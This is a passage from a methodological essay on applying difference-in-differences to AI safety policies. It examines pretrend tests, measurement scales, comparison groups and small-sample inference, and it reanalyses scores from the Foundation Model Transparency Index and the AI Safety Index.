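Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, makes two criticisms of such tests. One is that they often have little power, so they are unlikely to detect a real difference in trends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that treated developers get worse by two points a year relative to the others for reasons unrelated to the policy. If the estimated change in the gap has a standard error of two points, a test at the 5% level will detect the difference in trends only 17% of the time. In the other 83%, the evaluator will report that the trends were parallel and attribute the next year's two-point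 change to the policy.

The second criticism is that regression to the mean can make estimates that pass the test more biased than estimates in general. The last score before the policy is both the end of the earlier trend and the baseline for the effect. If the gap is really growing by two points a year, the test is more likely to be passed when luck made the last gap look smaller than it was. That luck then disappears, so the gap appears to grow by more than two points. If the noise in each year's gap is independent and equally large, the average bias in the invented comparisons that pass is 2.3 points instead of 2.

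Passing a parallel-trends test is even less informative after matching, because the evaluator has chosen comparison developers whose earlier scores resemble those of the treated ones. *Difference-in-differences and matching on outcomes* (2019) reports that the test does not reliably show whether the matching worked when it is run on a matched sample. It recommends publishing the matched and unmatched estimates side by side and examining how outcomes change around the start of the intervention. In simulations by Illenberger and colleagues, matching on earlier trends instead of levels did not cause false findings. But Garrido warns that an apparent trend may be due to chance, in which case it too will regress.

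A longer record of earlier data is more convincing because a difference in trends would have had much more time to emerge. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog gives this reason for always preferring ten more periods of earlier data. But ten years ago, most of today's leading AI developers did not exist or did not sell chatbots.

### How far could the trends have diverged?

Instead of asking whether trends are parallel, Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, ask how far from parallel they would have to be to change the conclusion. One version of their method assumes that any divergence after the policy is at most M times the largest divergence seen before it. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) describes this as a limit on how much worse the violation can get:

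size of divergence after ≤ M × largest divergence before

With M = 0, trends are exactly parallel. With M = 1, the divergence after the policy can be as bad as the worst one before it. If an invented estimate is −6 points, and the gap between the groups had changed by at most two points a year in the past, the range for the true effect is:

| M | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | −6 |
| 1 | −8 to −4 |
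| 2 | −10 to −2 |
| 3 | −12 to 0 |

The conclusion that the policy helped holds as long as M is below 3. These ranges ignore sampling error, which would widen them. According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of recent methods, the published version produces wider intervals when the earlier trends are uncertain. By contrast, noisy data make a conventional test easier to pass.

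Mendez (2026), in *How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?*, applies the method to the expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Some states expanded it in 2014 and others did not, and difference-in-differences puts the effect on insurance coverage at 6.18 percentage points. The conclusion that coverage rose holds until the departure from parallel trends after the expansion is between 1.5 and 2 times as large as the largest one before it.

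A second version limits how sharply the difference in trends can change. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) points out that at its strictest setting, also written M = 0, this version extends the earlier trend in a straight line. That is reasonable if the groups have been drifting apart steadily, but it can be very wrong if one group has just had a bad year. In the signers example, the gap rose from 9 to 15 before the commitment and returned to 9 afterwards. A straight line predicts a gap of 21, so the useless commitment appears to have improved scores by 12 points, twice the original error.

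The version based on past divergence does better here. The gap grew by six points before the commitment, so with M = 1 the possible effects run from −12 to 0, which includes the true effect. But this works only if the data show the rise as well as the fall. An evaluator with only one score from before the policy cannot calculate this range.

### Points or percentages

Whether trends are parallel can also depend on the units of measurement. Suppose comparison developers reduce their failure rate from 4% to 2% while treated developers reduce theirs from 8% to 5%. In percentage points, the treated developers improved by three and the others by two, so the policy helped by one point. In relative terms, the comparison developers halved their failure rate. If the treated developers had done the same, they would have reached 4%. Their actual rate of 5% is a quarter higher than that, so the policy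 did harm.

Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. When two groups start at different levels and both change, trends that are parallel in points are generally not parallel in percentages. The conflict is worst when failure rates are near zero, where developers hope to get them. If the comparison developers go from 12% to 6%, and the treated developers start at 4%, parallel trends in points would predict an impossible failure rate of −2%.

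Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) prove in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that parallel trends holds on every scale that preserves the order of outcomes essentially only if treatment is as good as random, if the distribution of outcomes in each group would have stayed the same over time without treatment, or if the population is a mixture of people for whom one or the other is true. None of these conditions describes leading AI developers, which change their products every few months and do not come under policies at random.

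Their paper also shows that for an outcome with only two values, such as a safe or unsafe answer, parallel trends on one scale implies parallel trends on all scales. This result applies only to relabelling individual answers, for instance scoring failures as 10 instead of 1. It doesn't cover taking percentages or logarithms of a group's benchmark failure rate, which can reverse the conclusion, as the example above shows.

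Roth and Sant'Anna offer a test for cases where the scale clearly matters, and illustrate it with American minimum wages. They used wages in states that did not raise their minimum to predict how many people in the other states would have earned each amount without the increase. Starting from 2007, the method predicted a negative number of workers earning between about $5 and $7 an hour in 2015, which is impossible in the same way as a failure rate of −2%. Starting from 2010, they found no clear sign of this problem, but they caution that this does not rule out that the scale matters.

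For incident counts, a relative scale usually makes more sense, because growth in the use of AI multiplies the number of incidents instead of adding a fixed number. Suppose comparison developers go from 100 incidents to 150 and treated developers from 20 to 25. Adding 50 incidents to the treated group would imply an expected total of 70, which is absurd for developers with a fifth of the comparison group's incidents. Multiplying by 1.5 implies 30. *Concerns in DID*, part of an online guide to data analysis, gives a regression model for this version of parallel trends. With two groups and two periods, and no other variables, its estimate reduces to

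relative effect = (25 / 20) / (150 / 100) − 1 = −17%

The better scale is less obvious for failure rates. If a shared improvement in training methods removes the same proportion of failures from every model, changes should be measured in percentages. Points are the better scale if a benchmark's publishers drop a batch of prompts that every model failed, since this changes every model's score by about the same number of points. An evaluator should choose the scale before looking at the results, preferably by checking which one kept the groups parallel in earlier years, and should report results on both scales if they differ.

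### How to tell which situation applies

The remedy for a bad year does harm when the groups have always been different, so an evaluator has to find out which situation applies. Scores from several years before the policy can help. If underlying levels are stable and the policy has no effect, the gap between treated and comparison developers in the two invented examples should look like this:

| What led to the policy | Two years before the last score | One year before it | Last score before the policy | After |
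|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad score | 9 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| A lasting difference | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the gap jumped just before the policy, and a bad result prompted the policy, the evaluator should use an earlier baseline or compare the treated developers with others that had an equally bad year. If the gap was steady, and developers came under the policy because of something lasting, such as their revenue or location, the evaluator should use the whole comparison group and not match on scores. If there was both a steady gap and a jump, an earlier baseline without matching is better, because it would give the right answer in both rows of the table.

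This requires at least three pre-policy scores for every developer, all from the same test, and a written record of when and why each developer came under the policy. The record may be more useful than the scores. With only four signers, their average score in any one earlier year would typically be about four points from its expected value, so noise could easily produce or hide a six-point jump. A law's revenue threshold, or a company's announcement that it is responding to a scandal, is much easier to interpret.

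## Which AI policies leave a usable comparison group?

Difference-in-differences needs suitable developers that the policy did not affect. The main policies that someone might try to evaluate this way are three sets of voluntary commitments and three American state laws:

| Policy | Who comes under it | When | Possible comparison | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Seven companies, then eight more, then Apple | July 2023, September 2023, July 2024 | Later signers | The two main rounds were two months apart |
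| Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first | May 2024 | Chinese developers | 17 Chinese companies signed something similar |
| EU Code of Practice | 21 companies, and xAI in part | From summer 2025 | Meta, Chinese developers | Non-signers must still obey the law behind the Code |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | January 2026 | Smaller developers | Leading developers had already done much of what it requires |
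| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | January 2027 | Smaller developers | SB 53 already covers the same companies |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers of such models | January 2027 | Smaller developers | SB 53 already covers the same companies |

All of these comparisons have serious flaws, though some are worse than others.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and reporting publicly on safety. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

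In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

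| Signing round | Scores (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69.0 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Adobe 50, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, Palantir 37, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 | 44.6 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13.3 |

(The paper's text gives Adobe 36.7%, but its averages are only consistent with 50%.)

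These scores can't show whether the commitments worked, even for the companies that signed first, because each company was scored only once, after it signed. The July signers' average of 69% could be a rise from 40%, a fall from 75% or no change. Comparing the two rounds doesn't solve this, because both groups signed. The gap between them would be 24.4 points whether signing added 20 points to every company's score or none. At most, the comparison could show the effect of signing two months earlier. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains much, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. They suspect that the July signers' business practices fitted the commitments better.

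Some of the indicators support this suspicion. The White House asked companies that mostly do not develop models to protect model weights, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they have good commercial reasons to do anyway. The researchers' automated search also covered what each company had done since the start of 2023, so some actions that earned points may be older than the commitments.

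The study also cannot separate the effect of signing early from that of being a large AI company. Six of the seven July signers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and those six have the highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored below the September average.

A researcher could reconstruct a baseline by applying the same indicators to what each company had published by June 2023, although companies often take down old documents. The comparison would also need companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments require companies to report afterwards what they changed "relative to what they may have done absent making such commitments". The companies are probably best placed to know this counterfactual, but they also have an interest in the answer.

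### A gap that was there before the policy

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2025. Signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, and following it is one way for providers to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed the safety and security chapter but not the transparency and copyright chapters. Meta did not sign any of it, and TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies.

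*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose about their models. The eight that signed the Code, counting xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on average than the five that did not.

The Code is unlikely to have caused this 11-point gap. The research team and seven of the companies prepared the reports behind the scores in May and June 2025, before the Code appeared. The companies could still add information in August and September, but Wan and colleagues believe that the Code had not yet influenced how much companies disclosed. The comparison therefore works as a placebo test, and it shows an "effect" of a policy that had hardly begun. The same comparison with scores from 2027 would probably show a gap even if the Code achieved nothing.

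The signers' lead also depends on two companies. Without IBM, which scored 95, it shrinks to 4.1 points, and without both IBM and Writer, the signers do slightly worse than the non-signers. Scores also differed by how the researchers obtained the information. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the other six averaged 25, and signers were more likely to have written their own. Signers led by about eight points among the companies that wrote their own reports and by two among the rest.

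Companies chose whether to sign, which economists call self-selection. Meta objected that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews (2025). xAI criticized the chapters it rejected for "overreach", TechInformed reported. A company is more likely to sign if it already does most of what a code requires or plans to do so soon.

If signers were more transparent to begin with, difference-in-differences would remove that gap once a second round of scores was available. But if they signed because they were about to publish more anyway, their scores would have risen faster than non-signers' even without the Code, and the estimated effect of the Code would include that extra rise. Scores from before the Code can show whether a gap already existed, but not what a company was planning to publish.

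The Index may also miss some of the Code's effects. Wan and colleagues note that Google's latest safety framework mentions harmful manipulation, a risk that developers of the most advanced models should manage under the Code. This suggests that the Code influenced the framework, but changing what a document covers may not earn a company more points for transparency.

### Comparison developers with policies of their own

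Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the AI Act, so it is not an ideal comparison for the other large American developers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign must show their compliance in other ways. Comparing Google with Meta would therefore estimate the effect of signing the Code rather than obeying the same law by other means. The comparison could show no effect even if the law had greatly improved both companies.

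The law's timing is also unclear. Its duties for these companies began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. An evaluator would have to decide whether the year between the start of the duties and the start of enforcement counts as "before" or "after".

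The Seoul commitments have a similar problem. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Nine had already made commitments to the White House, so for them an evaluator could at best measure what the second promise added to the first. The other seven included xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

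Chinese developers that did not sign the Seoul commitments, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, provide a comparison group for only about seven months after the signing. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including these two, signed similar safety commitments through an industry association. The Seoul signers had until February 2025 to publish their frameworks, so this comparison ended before the main deadline. By the end of 2024, all nine companies in the latest AI Safety Index had signed at least one set of safety commitments.

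If the Seoul commitments and the Chinese commitments each lowered failure scores by, say, six points, difference-in-differences would subtract one effect from the other and give an estimated effect of zero for the Seoul commitments.

Some companies that signed at the White House but not in Seoul, such as Adobe and Palantir, could also serve as a comparison group. But they do not compete to build the most advanced models, so they had little reason to write a framework for those models' severe risks, and their safety metrics may follow quite different trends.

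### Laws that developers see coming

A law has one advantage over a voluntary commitment because companies cannot simply decline it. According to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the strictest duties and must publish a safety framework and follow it. Neither threshold depends on a developer's safety results, so regression to the mean is less of a worry.

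But a law can change what companies do before it takes effect. SB 53 was proposed in January 2025, signed in September, and took effect on 1 January 2026. According to its preamble, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Some may have done so because of their Seoul commitments, and some because they expected regulation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, advises policymakers to use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation".

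Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers have a failure score of 60 when a legislator proposes a law. As they prepare for it, their score falls to 56 by the day the law takes effect, then to 54 a year later. If nothing else changed, the law lowered the score by six points, but a study that starts on the day it takes effect finds a drop of only two. A baseline from before the proposal would capture the full drop. For SB 53, that baseline would come from 2024, but most of the same developers were already working on frameworks for the Seoul commitments that year.

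The comparison group is also weak. Developers that train models above the computing threshold but fall below the revenue threshold still have to publish basic reports on their new models and report critical safety incidents. The legislature fully exempted developers below the computing threshold because it considered them less dangerous, so their safety metrics may well follow a different trend from those of the leading companies. Companies can also cross the thresholds as they grow, and a developer that crosses the computing threshold by training a much larger model comes under the law just as its product changes.

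Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, so outsiders will probably not be able to count incidents by company. Even if they could, there would be no comparable count for developers that the reporting requirement doesn't cover.

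New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York requires large developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to write more detailed frameworks than California requires. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. KPMG (2026) describes it as based on the California and New York laws, with added annual independent audits that begin in 2028.

Differences between neighbouring states' laws are much less useful to researchers here than in many other fields, or than they were for studying Connecticut's speeding crackdown, because the same few developers operate in all three states. Any large developer covered by the Illinois law will also be covered by California's. The audits are the most distinctive new requirement, but the developers not subject to them will be too small to make a good comparison. More laws of this kind may follow, since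 CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### Effects that spread to the comparison group

Developers usually offer the same model in many places. If a company adds a safeguard to satisfy California, users in Texas will probably get it too. Other companies can then copy it. The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports that are partly meant to help companies keep voluntary commitments, and anyone can read them. These are examples of spillover, in which a policy affects those it does not cover. If the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, then

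estimate = effect on treated developers − effect on comparison developers

If a law lowers treated developers' failure scores by six points, and the comparison developers copy them and lower their own scores by four, the estimated effect is only two points.

Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 transparency indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. This doesn't prove that the companies copy one another, and the researchers knew of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what they disclose. But the similarity makes it hard to choose a comparison group, because the developers most like the treated ones are the most likely to have followed the same trend without the policy and also the most likely to be affected by it.

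Spillover can also make a policy look better than it is. If a stricter chatbot drives people with harmful requests to a competitor, incidents will fall at the first company and rise at the second. Difference-in-differences with the second company as the comparison group would count the shift twice, once as an improvement at the first company and again as a deterioration at the second.

### When the comparison developers signed first

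When developers sign a commitment at different times, those that have already signed can be a poor comparison group for those just signing. In 2021, the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon published a proof that the standard regression for such data makes this comparison automatically, and that it can produce badly wrong estimates if the policy's effect grows over time.

In the following invented example, a commitment lowers failure scores by four points in its first year and by ten in its second. There is no luck and no trend. The early signers sign at the start of 2025 and an equal number of late signers at the start of 2026:

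| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signers | 50 | 46 | 40 |
| Late signers | 50 | 50 | 46 |

From 2024 to 2025, the early signers improve by four points and the late signers stay the same, so the estimate is −4, which is correct. From 2025 to 2026, the late signers improve by four points, but the early signers improve by another six because their commitment is still taking effect. The estimate is therefore −4 − (−6) = +2, so the commitment appears to have harmed the late signers even though it helped them.

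The standard regression, which accounts for a permanent difference between the groups and for changes that affect everyone in a given year, averages the two and gives −1. The true average over the three cases in which a group had signed is −6.

An evaluator would have this problem if they compared the September 2023 signers of the White House commitments with the July signers, compared Apple with the 15 companies that had signed before it, or used developers already under SB 53 as the comparison group for a later state law. They can avoid it by comparing new signers only with developers that have not signed yet. In the example, this leaves one valid comparison, from 2024 to 2025, and the effect on the late signers remains unknown because nobody is left to compare them with.

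### What nine developers can show

Even a perfect comparison group would be small. With so few companies, the usual formulas for statistical significance are unreliable. A common alternative is a permutation test, which extends the placebo test used for California's tobacco programme to groups of treated units. The evaluator counts how many possible sets of "treated" developers, all of the same size, give an estimate at least as large as the real one. The real set is always one of them, which puts a floor under the p-value. For nine developers, the floors are:

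| Number of treated developers | Possible sets | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1/9 = 0.111 |
| 2 | 36 | 1/36 = 0.028 |
| 3 | 84 | 1/84 = 0.012 |
| 4 | 126 | 1/126 = 0.008 |

If only one of nine developers comes under a policy, a permutation test cannot give a significant result at the 5% level, even if that developer's failure rate falls to zero while everyone else's doubles. With four treated developers, significance is possible, but the treated group's result must be among the six most extreme of the 126 possible groups of four. A policy that moderately helps most of the four would often fall short of significance.

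The test also assumes that every set of developers was equally likely to come under the policy. There are 6,435 ways to choose seven July signers from the 15 companies in the first two White House rounds. Only 25 of them give a gap as large as the real one in either direction, so the p-value is 0.004. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the White House may have approached the best-prepared companies first. The same calculation for signers and non-signers of the EU Code gives a p-value of about 0.45, so that gap could easily be due to chance.

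Evaluators may hope to get around the small number of companies by using many benchmarks. With 50 results from each of nine developers, they would have 450 changes to analyse. But when a company replaces its model or reorganises its safety team, many of its results change together. If the correlation between two such changes at the same company is r, then

effective number of results = (developers × results each) / (1 + (results each − 1) × r)

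With r = 0.5, the 450 results carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and a standard error that ignores the correlation is about five times too small. Adding benchmarks would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent results can never exceed 9/r, which is also 18. The permutation test avoids this mistake if the evaluator first averages each company's results and then reassigns whole companies instead of individual results.

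### Contrasts within a company

One could reply that evaluators should compare groups of users within a company instead of comparing companies. Developers often introduce a change in some products or countries before others. Wan and colleagues quote Google describing how it opens new models to a small portion of users first and sometimes releases them country by country. If Google introduced safeguards the same way, users who didn't have them yet could serve as the comparison group.

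Suppose a company introduces a safeguard in Canada in March and in Australia in June. Between February and May, harmful replies fall from 30 to 20 per 10,000 conversations in Canada and from 28 to 25 in Australia. The estimated effect is −10 − (−3), or seven fewer harmful replies per 10,000 conversations. If the company updated its model in both countries in April, and the update had the same effect in each, that effect cancels out. So does the effect of anything else that influences both countries equally, such as a new head of safety. A comparison between companies could not separate such a change from the policy.

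The EU's AI Act may create usable comparison groups. Since August 2026, it has required chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI and has required labels on AI-generated images, video and audio, Xinhua reports. A company's users outside the EU are a plausible comparison group if it makes these changes only in the EU, but not if it makes them worldwide.

xAI's partial signature of the EU Code offers a different contrast. An evaluator could check whether xAI's safety practices, which the Code covers, improved more than its transparency practices, which it does not, and whether the difference was larger than at companies that signed everything. However, xAI chose the chapter itself, and the AI Act applies to all of these practices.

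Contrasts within a company have weaknesses too. A comparison of two countries has only two units, however many conversations it covers, so an election or a viral trick in one country could distort the result. A company may also introduce a safeguard first in a country where it has just had a scandal, which makes regression to the mean a problem again. To credit a law with the safeguard's effect, an evaluator would need separate evidence that the company would not have introduced the safeguard anyway.

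Still, a planned rollout across many products or countries, preferably in random order, should be more informative than any comparison of nine companies. At present, only the companies can run most such studies. None of the 13 developers in the Transparency Index published detailed usage statistics for its main model, so outsiders usually can't calculate the number of incidents per conversation in a given country.

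## Are the "before" and "after" scores measuring the same thing?

Outsiders who cannot experiment on a company's users have to work with published scores. A before-and-after comparison is fair only if the score measures the same thing both times. Difference-in-differences can correct for a change in what the score measures only if that change moves every developer's score by the same amount. The people who publish these scores often change the questions, the companies they cover or the way they collect evidence, and the companies replace the models that the scores describe.

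The best-documented example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). It measures how much companies disclose, not how safe their models are. But its creators explain each change they made and publish enough scores for outsiders to redo the comparison.

### A fall of 17 points

The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten companies, with an average of 37 out of 100. The average rose to 58 in the second edition, which came out in May 2024, the same month as the Seoul commitments. It fell to 41 in December 2025. Someone who used the last two averages as "before" and "after" might conclude that companies became far more secretive after promising to publish safety frameworks.

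The two averages cover different companies, however. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists four newcomers: DeepSeek with 32 points, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. Five of the 14 companies from 2024 are missing, including the one that had the top score of 85. The published averages imply that these five had scored about 63 on average. That leaves nine companies with scores in both years, whose results come from figures that Wan and colleagues and Stanford CRFM give:

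| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |

The average for these nine fell from 55.3 to 49.2, a drop of 6.1 points, or about a third of the headline figure. The rest comes from changes in which companies are counted. Removing the five departed companies from the 2024 average lowers it by 2.7 points, and adding the four newcomers to the 2025 average lowers that one by 8.5.

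Even a fall of 6.1 points is uncertain, because scores rose at some of the nine companies and fell at others. If we treat the companies as a random sample of similar firms, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10.

The way the researchers collected their evidence also changed. All nine companies wrote their own transparency reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, so the researchers searched for the information themselves. Leaving these two out nearly eliminates the fall, and then leaving out IBM brings it back:

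| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 58 | 40.7 | −17 |
| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| Those seven without IBM | 54.7 | 47.3 | −7.3 |

The third row is not necessarily the best estimate, because a company may stop writing reports as it becomes less open, and leaving that company out would hide a real decline. Mistral's fall is at least partly real, since anyone could download the weights of the model scored in 2024, while the company kept the weights of the model scored in 2025 private.

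### New questions under the same name

The indicators changed even more than the companies. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and only nine stayed the same.

Many of the changes made it harder to earn a point. In earlier editions, a company could earn one by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies now had to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and they could earn a point for information they lacked, such as a cloud provider's energy use, if they said who had it. Nobody has published an estimate of how much these changes affected the average score.

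The new indicators may also have spread the companies further apart. The standard deviation across the nine companies was 10 points in 2024 and 24 in 2025, so a ten-point gap was much less unusual in 2025. An evaluator predicting regression to the mean would need the version of the formula that allows for a change in spread. The correlation between the two years' scores is 0.51, but because the spread more than doubled, a company one point above the 2024 average was typically 1.2 points above the 2025 average.

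Wan and colleagues also looked at the same companies on the nine unchanged indicators, and give examples of information that companies stopped disclosing. In 2024, AI21 Labs said how much data it had trained its model on and OpenAI named its computing provider, but neither did so in 2025. This comparison is better evidence of a real decline than the headline average. But with only nine indicators, losing one point lowers a company's score by 11 percentage points, and the indicators kept in a redesign may not be typical of the rest.

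A better remedy is to score one year's evidence with both sets of indicators. Suppose a company scores 60 with the old set in 2024. In 2025, it scores 57 with the old set and 48 with the new one. Of the 12-point drop, three points come from reduced disclosure and nine from the new indicators. The researchers have published the companies' reports, so other people could try this. The comparison would still be imperfect, because companies wrote their 2025 reports to answer the new questions and may have left out things that only the old ones covered.

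### Did the lowest scorers gain the most?

The rise from 2023 to 2024 looks like a typical case of regression to the mean. Of the six companies in all three editions, the three with the lowest scores in 2023 gained 50, 29 and 15 points the next year, and the three with the highest scores gained 7, 1 and 6. The correlation between a company's 2023 score and its gain is −0.76.

Regression to the mean cannot explain most of this, though. It would make high scorers fall as well as low scorers rise, but all eight companies with scores in both years improved, by 19 points on average, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). Hugging Face was already among the leaders in 2023 and still gained 32 points.

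Errors in scoring are also too small. In 2023, two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 85.2% of the time, which leaves about 15 disputed indicators per company. Suppose, pessimistically, that the researchers had settled every dispute by tossing a coin. The resulting error would have a standard deviation of √(14.8 × 0.25), or 1.9 points. The six companies' scores had a standard deviation of 15.4 points, so if scoring were the only source of transient variation, reliability would be

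ρ = 1 − 1.9² / 15.4² = 0.98

Amazon's score was 24 points below the average of the six. With this reliability, regression to the mean should have raised it by less than half a point, but it rose by 29. A company's disclosure may also vary temporarily in other ways, such as which documents it had published when the researchers looked, but it is hard to see how these could account for a gain of that size.

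Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second of the six companies in 2023, but last and second-to-last in 2025. The correlation between the 2023 and 2025 scores is about −0.5. Independent errors can pull a correlation towards zero but not systematically below it, so either something real changed or the correlation is negative by chance, which is quite possible with six companies.

There are several better explanations for the large gains of 2024:

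- The researchers changed their method. In 2023 they searched for what companies had already published, and in 2024 they asked companies to write reports. The 14 companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Roughly half of AI21 Labs' 75 points came from such information, which would account for about three-quarters of its 50-point gain.
- Low scorers had more left to disclose. Amazon could still earn 88 points after 2023, but Meta could earn only 46.
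- Some points were easy to collect once someone asked. Several companies earned points by explaining that they did not use human labour to create training data.
- A poor score in public may have embarrassed companies into disclosing more. Some set up internal procedures for the Index, so publishing it was itself an intervention.

The effort a company puts into its answers still affects its score. In 2025, the researchers sent every company its provisional score and invited a response. The average score then rose by 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The average gain from a few weeks of correspondence was larger than the fall in the nine companies' scores between 2024 and 2025.

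The gains of 2024 were real, since the companies published information the public had not had. But a questionnaire probably produced much of the improvement, and an evaluator could easily credit that improvement to a law or commitment from the same months.

### Two editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute kept its AI Safety Index much more stable. The Summer 2026 edition retained all 35 indicators from Winter 2025 and added the two on safety incidents and military use. Two of the eight reviewers left and one new reviewer joined. Eight companies appear in both editions:

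| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

The institute's summary of the later edition highlights Meta, which rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI, which fell from fourth to seventh. These changes in rank exaggerate how far apart the companies had been, because only 0.19 grade points separated fourth place from eighth in the winter. DeepSeek's score fell slightly more than xAI's.

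Regression to the mean can explain little of either change. In the winter, the five lower-ranked companies averaged 1.08. xAI fell 0.52 points, but it started only 0.09 above that average, so regression within the group would have lowered its score by 0.09 even if its lead had been pure luck. Meta started just above the average, so regression would not have raised its score.

A change in the evidence is a more plausible partial explanation. The institute sends each company a survey with about 35 questions, 16 of them on policies for whistleblowers. xAI answered it in the winter but not in the summer, while Meta answered only in the summer. One indicator for information sharing is whether a company completed the survey. Meta's grade for information sharing rose from D− to D+, while xAI's fell from C to D. xAI's grade for governance, which includes whistleblowing, also fell from D to F.

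These two areas account for about three-quarters of xAI's decline, if we convert the letter grades to numbers. That doesn't prove the survey caused the decline, since a reviewer might have judged the same evidence more harshly. Refusing to answer may also be a fair reason for a lower transparency grade. But xAI's governance could have stayed the same while the reviewers learned less about it.

The two new indicators probably matter less for these companies. Both belong to the current harms area, where xAI already had an F in the winter and so could not get a lower grade. Meta's grade in that area fell from D+ to D−, so its overall score rose despite the new indicators. Without this area, the letter grades imply a rise of about 0.3 points for Meta and a fall of about 0.5 for xAI. Some of the difference is surely real, since the reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework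 and criticised xAI for gaps in its testing for dangerous capabilities.

The reviewers grade whole areas rather than individual indicators, so the 35 retained indicators have no scores of their own to compare. Outsiders therefore can't leave out the added indicators and recalculate the summer grades.

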